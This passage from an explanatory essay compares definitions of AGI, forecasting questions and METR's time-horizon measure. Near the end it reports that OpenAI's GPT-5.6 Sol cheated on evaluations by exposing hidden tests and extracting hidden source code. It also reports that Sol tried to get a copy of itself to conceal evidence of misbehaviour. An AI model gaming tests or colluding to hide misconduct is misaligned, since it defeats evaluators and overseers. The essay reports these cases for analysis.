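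That analysis of the phrase is useful however the technology develops, but the ARC verdict is out of date. It relies on the 24% score that won the restricted 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, and the best systems have since passed 90%. Aguilera Briones says his verdicts apply only to evidence from 2024 and 2025. He also chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave all the ratings himself, and he acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether other judges would agree.

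He is particularly concerned about countries that use definitions written elsewhere. According to a regional index he cites, Latin America receives about 1.12% of global AI investment but produces about 6.6% of world output. He wants its governments to be able to challenge an imported definition, check for themselves whether a system meets it, and refuse later changes, though he does not expect them to write every standard themselves. The investment figures show that the region is likely to have little influence over such standards, but they do not show that any definition of AGI has yet harmed it.

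The procedure can't determine which definition should govern. But Aguilera Briones suggests that a definition can be better or worse for a stated purpose, which weakens the step from "no fact about machines selects a threshold" to "interests select it". He designed his criteria for reaching public verdicts. People who only want to coordinate their research can tolerate a vaguer term, while forecasters need one that follows measurable trends. A regulator who wants early warning of danger may accept some false alarms, which would be intolerable in a contract that cancels a payment.

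Suppose a government wants to act before machines can replace most office workers. A threshold that machines reach only after the workers have been replaced comes too late, and evidence about hiring could show that. Citizens may still disagree about whether to protect the workers, and companies will lobby over it. But once the government has stated its purpose, a lobbyist who proposes a later threshold has to explain how it would give the warning in time.

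## Forecasting questions and named capabilities in place of AGI

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive needs a rule for deciding whether it has. Two forecasting organisations have written such rules, and in 2026 their median dates ranged from 2027 to 2050. Other researchers do without the term and measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, or whether it has a specific dangerous ability.

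### Why the definitions came apart

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, argued in 2026 that the term AGI had stopped being useful. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI systems did single jobs such as filtering spam, they were far from all of these ideas, and the term worked well enough as a label for something much more general. Today's best systems meet some definitions of AGI and not others.

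In Toner's account, this happened because AI improved unevenly. If it had progressed smoothly from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, a machine might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered. They do matter for GPT-6 Astra. Its ARC-AGI-3 result with the Provider Adapter harness gives it a good claim to meet Chollet's definition, but its 41.4% on AutomationBench is hard to reconcile with the definition in OpenAI's charter.

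Like Irving, Toner accepts that a vague term can give useful direction when the goal is distant, but thinks "AGI" misleads people once they are close to it. One person may use it to mean OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another a system that could run civilisation without humans, and a third a conscious machine that works like a brain. All three could say that AGI is five years away and be predicting very different things.

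### Questions with rules for an answer

Forecasters can't leave the meaning open, because someone has to score their predictions. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a question on a public forecasting site, defined AGI as a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award
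- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A Winograd schema tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" is the ladder, but if "long" becomes "short", "it" is the van. The system also had to be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem, so four specialised programs joined together would not count. Metaculus described all the conditions as easy for a typical college-educated person, although about three-quarters of students score below the required SAT mark.

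The site later renamed the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), and much the same tests now define only "weakly general" AI.

By February 2026, AI models had reportedly met three of the four conditions. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that credits GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. The rules require a single model to meet all the conditions, but a newer model could presumably meet these three. A personal blog post, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, describes the question as resolved in spirit but still open because of the fourth condition, the game Montezuma's Revenge.

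Researchers used Atari games to test learning programs when the question opened in 2020, but language model developers now have little reason to run this test. Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that a current model might pass it. The question can still stay open until someone demonstrates a system that meets all four conditions, or a developer makes a "confident credible statement" that its system can, so it could remain open for years after most people have lost interest in the last condition. A company could also close it with a press release, though if anyone disputes the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

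Metaculus also has a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Manifold, a prediction market, lists the conditions in its copy of the question. A unified system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and can send pictures and sound. With suitable robotic parts, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions that Hendrycks and colleagues developed, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

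*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises this definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so a system that could do most remote office jobs might fail on the model car. But none of the conditions requires a system to pursue a goal over a long period or come up with a new scientific idea, so a system that passed them all might be unable to do those jobs.

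The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition based on work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute fixes the human baseline at 2025 performance, which keeps the standard from rising as people learn to work with AI.

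The institute asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year that would happen if it did. The outcome therefore depends on a vote, even though the definition is detailed. If the AI effect makes panelists reluctant to call a machine AGI, a majority will agree later, even if the machine already meets every condition.

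| Question | Main requirement | Forecasters | Median date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Conversation, pronouns, school mathematics and one Atari game | About 1,800 site users | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | A harder Turing test, a model car, exams and programming | About 1,900 site users | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | A panel of experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

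### Twenty years between the forecasts

Opinion varies widely around the Metaculus medians. On the harder question, the middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036. On the easier one, it starts on 23 September 2026, which has already passed. The range can start in the past because, under the rules, the answer is the date a system was first publicly described, even if nobody recognises until later that it qualified.

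Differences in definition explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The two Metaculus questions have similar numbers of forecasters, yet their medians are about three years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers that shows a larger effect. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Full automation requires employers to put the machines to work, which can take much longer than building them. Even when the definition stayed the same, asking the question differently moved the dates by 10 to 15 years.

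The condition attached to the 2050 date makes the gap look smaller than it is. The institute's median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050. Multiplying these gives a 40% chance by 2050. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. That would put the unconditional median at roughly 2057, though this estimate combines the medians of two separate answers.

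Metaculus forecasters have much less doubt that their event will happen. In August 2025, they gave only a 2.3% chance that weakly general AI would arrive after 2200, so the condition would hardly change their median.

The choice of respondents also matters, though its effect is harder to isolate. 80,000 Hours says Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. It also cites a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate political predictions, used Metaculus's definition and gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the difference may reflect what the forecasters knew at the time as well as who they were.

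The institute also asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Three groups answered within the same few weeks, so their forecasts are easier to compare. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters and experts were also close on AGI itself, at 2047 and 2050.

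The work-based definition is therefore probably the largest single reason for the gap, but finding out exactly how many years it adds would require asking the same people both questions at the same time. Definitions can't explain all the variation in forecasts. Metaculus kept the same conditions for the harder question, yet its median moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October 2025, then to November 2030 in 2026. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

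### Human time as a unit

Researchers can also measure progress on a scale that has no point marked as AGI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method.

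They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a program for the command line, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours.

Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, then did most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

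probability of success = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1, and zero to 0.5. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h minus log t is zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. Its predicted chance of success is 80% on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical of the models Kwa and colleagues studied, where the difference was four to six times.

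They estimated the horizon of GPT-2, a model from 2019, at two seconds and that of o3 at 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. People supply the unit for this measure, as horses did for horsepower, but the scale continues past the best programmer just as horsepower continues past the strongest horse, and no point on it counts as human level.

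The tasks must still be ones that people can finish, since otherwise there is no human time to measure. That time also depends on who does the task. On a set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than with what someone who already knows the project could do.

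A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can do every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Other kinds of work give very different horizons. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), said that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with roughly two hours for software. A single number for all kinds of work would again depend on the mix of tasks.

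He also thought there was a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon. If a machine can do anything people can do, it won't fail at any task length where people succeed, so no point on the scale would mark AGI. Forecasters who use the horizon to predict advanced AI have to guess how quickly its growth will speed up. In one model, changing that guess alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

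### Where the measure ran out

The time horizon has no fixed maximum score, but its task set still has a longest task. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more. Human testers had done just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. In March, METR calculated that correcting for errors in task lengths might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

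In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts in which it cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

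The highest figure is so large because, when a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, its curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range that METR tested. The horizon is then a guess about tasks far longer than any in the set. The lowest figure counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. A client who wanted working software would agree with METR's choice, while someone worried about computer security might find the cheating the most informative result of the test.

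### Thresholds for particular dangers

Toner recommends that people who expect AI to change the world name the development they think will do it and explain why. She gives four examples. AI that fully automates AI research could lead to an explosion of machine intelligence. AI as adaptable as humans could cause massive, permanent job losses. AI could dispense with people once it no longer needs them to supply its energy and chips. Conscious AI would change how people ought to treat it. These developments could come years apart, and they call for different responses.

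AI companies' safety frameworks already work this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has thresholds called High and Critical for abilities such as cyberattacks and improving AI. A model would be Critical in the cyber category if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has committed to having safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical.

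In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR did not have to decide whether Sol was intelligent or AGI to reach this conclusion.

Because its own measurement had just failed, METR relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. When METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement, it could cite a measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. A threshold for a named capability is easier to interpret than one for AGI, but not necessarily easier to test.

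The question of who decides also remains. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Sarma and colleagues want governments to use similar triggers for revising their plans. One would be an AI system that can complete several-week software projects by itself, and another would be AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Officials could prepare for either without agreeing on a date for AGI.

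Forecasters also find out sooner when a specific prediction is wrong. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the growth the experts expected by December had already happened, whereas their median date for AGI may take decades to check.

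### What a list can miss

A list covers only the dangers that its authors have thought of. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defined generality by a system's ability to do tasks its engineers never imagined, and if they are right that current models are general in this sense, no list drawn up in advance will be complete. A model may also stay below every threshold and still be dangerous because it can combine abilities. For example, it might be unable to break into a hospital's network by hacking alone or to run a large fraud, but able to persuade one employee to reveal a password and then use it to enter the network.

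GPT-5.6 Sol provides some support for this worry. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A test of whether Sol could automate AI research would not have revealed this tendency, because it would measure only the model's capabilities. OpenAI found the incidents by extensively monitoring the behaviour of its own staff's AI systems.

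But adding the word AGI to the list would not have helped either, since people can know that a model is general without knowing which danger to look for. Broad monitoring does more to reveal unexpected behaviour, and regulators can use a broad measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, to decide which models to examine closely. Named thresholds are more useful for deciding what to do next.

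Toner's own list still includes some generality. AI "as adaptable as humans" is close to what Voss meant by AGI more than twenty years ago, and testing for it would require more than software tasks or small games. Unlike people who simply say "AGI", Toner states the consequence she expects, massive job losses, so someone who disagrees can ask whether a machine could cause those losses without being as adaptable as a person, perhaps by doing a few common jobs very cheaply.
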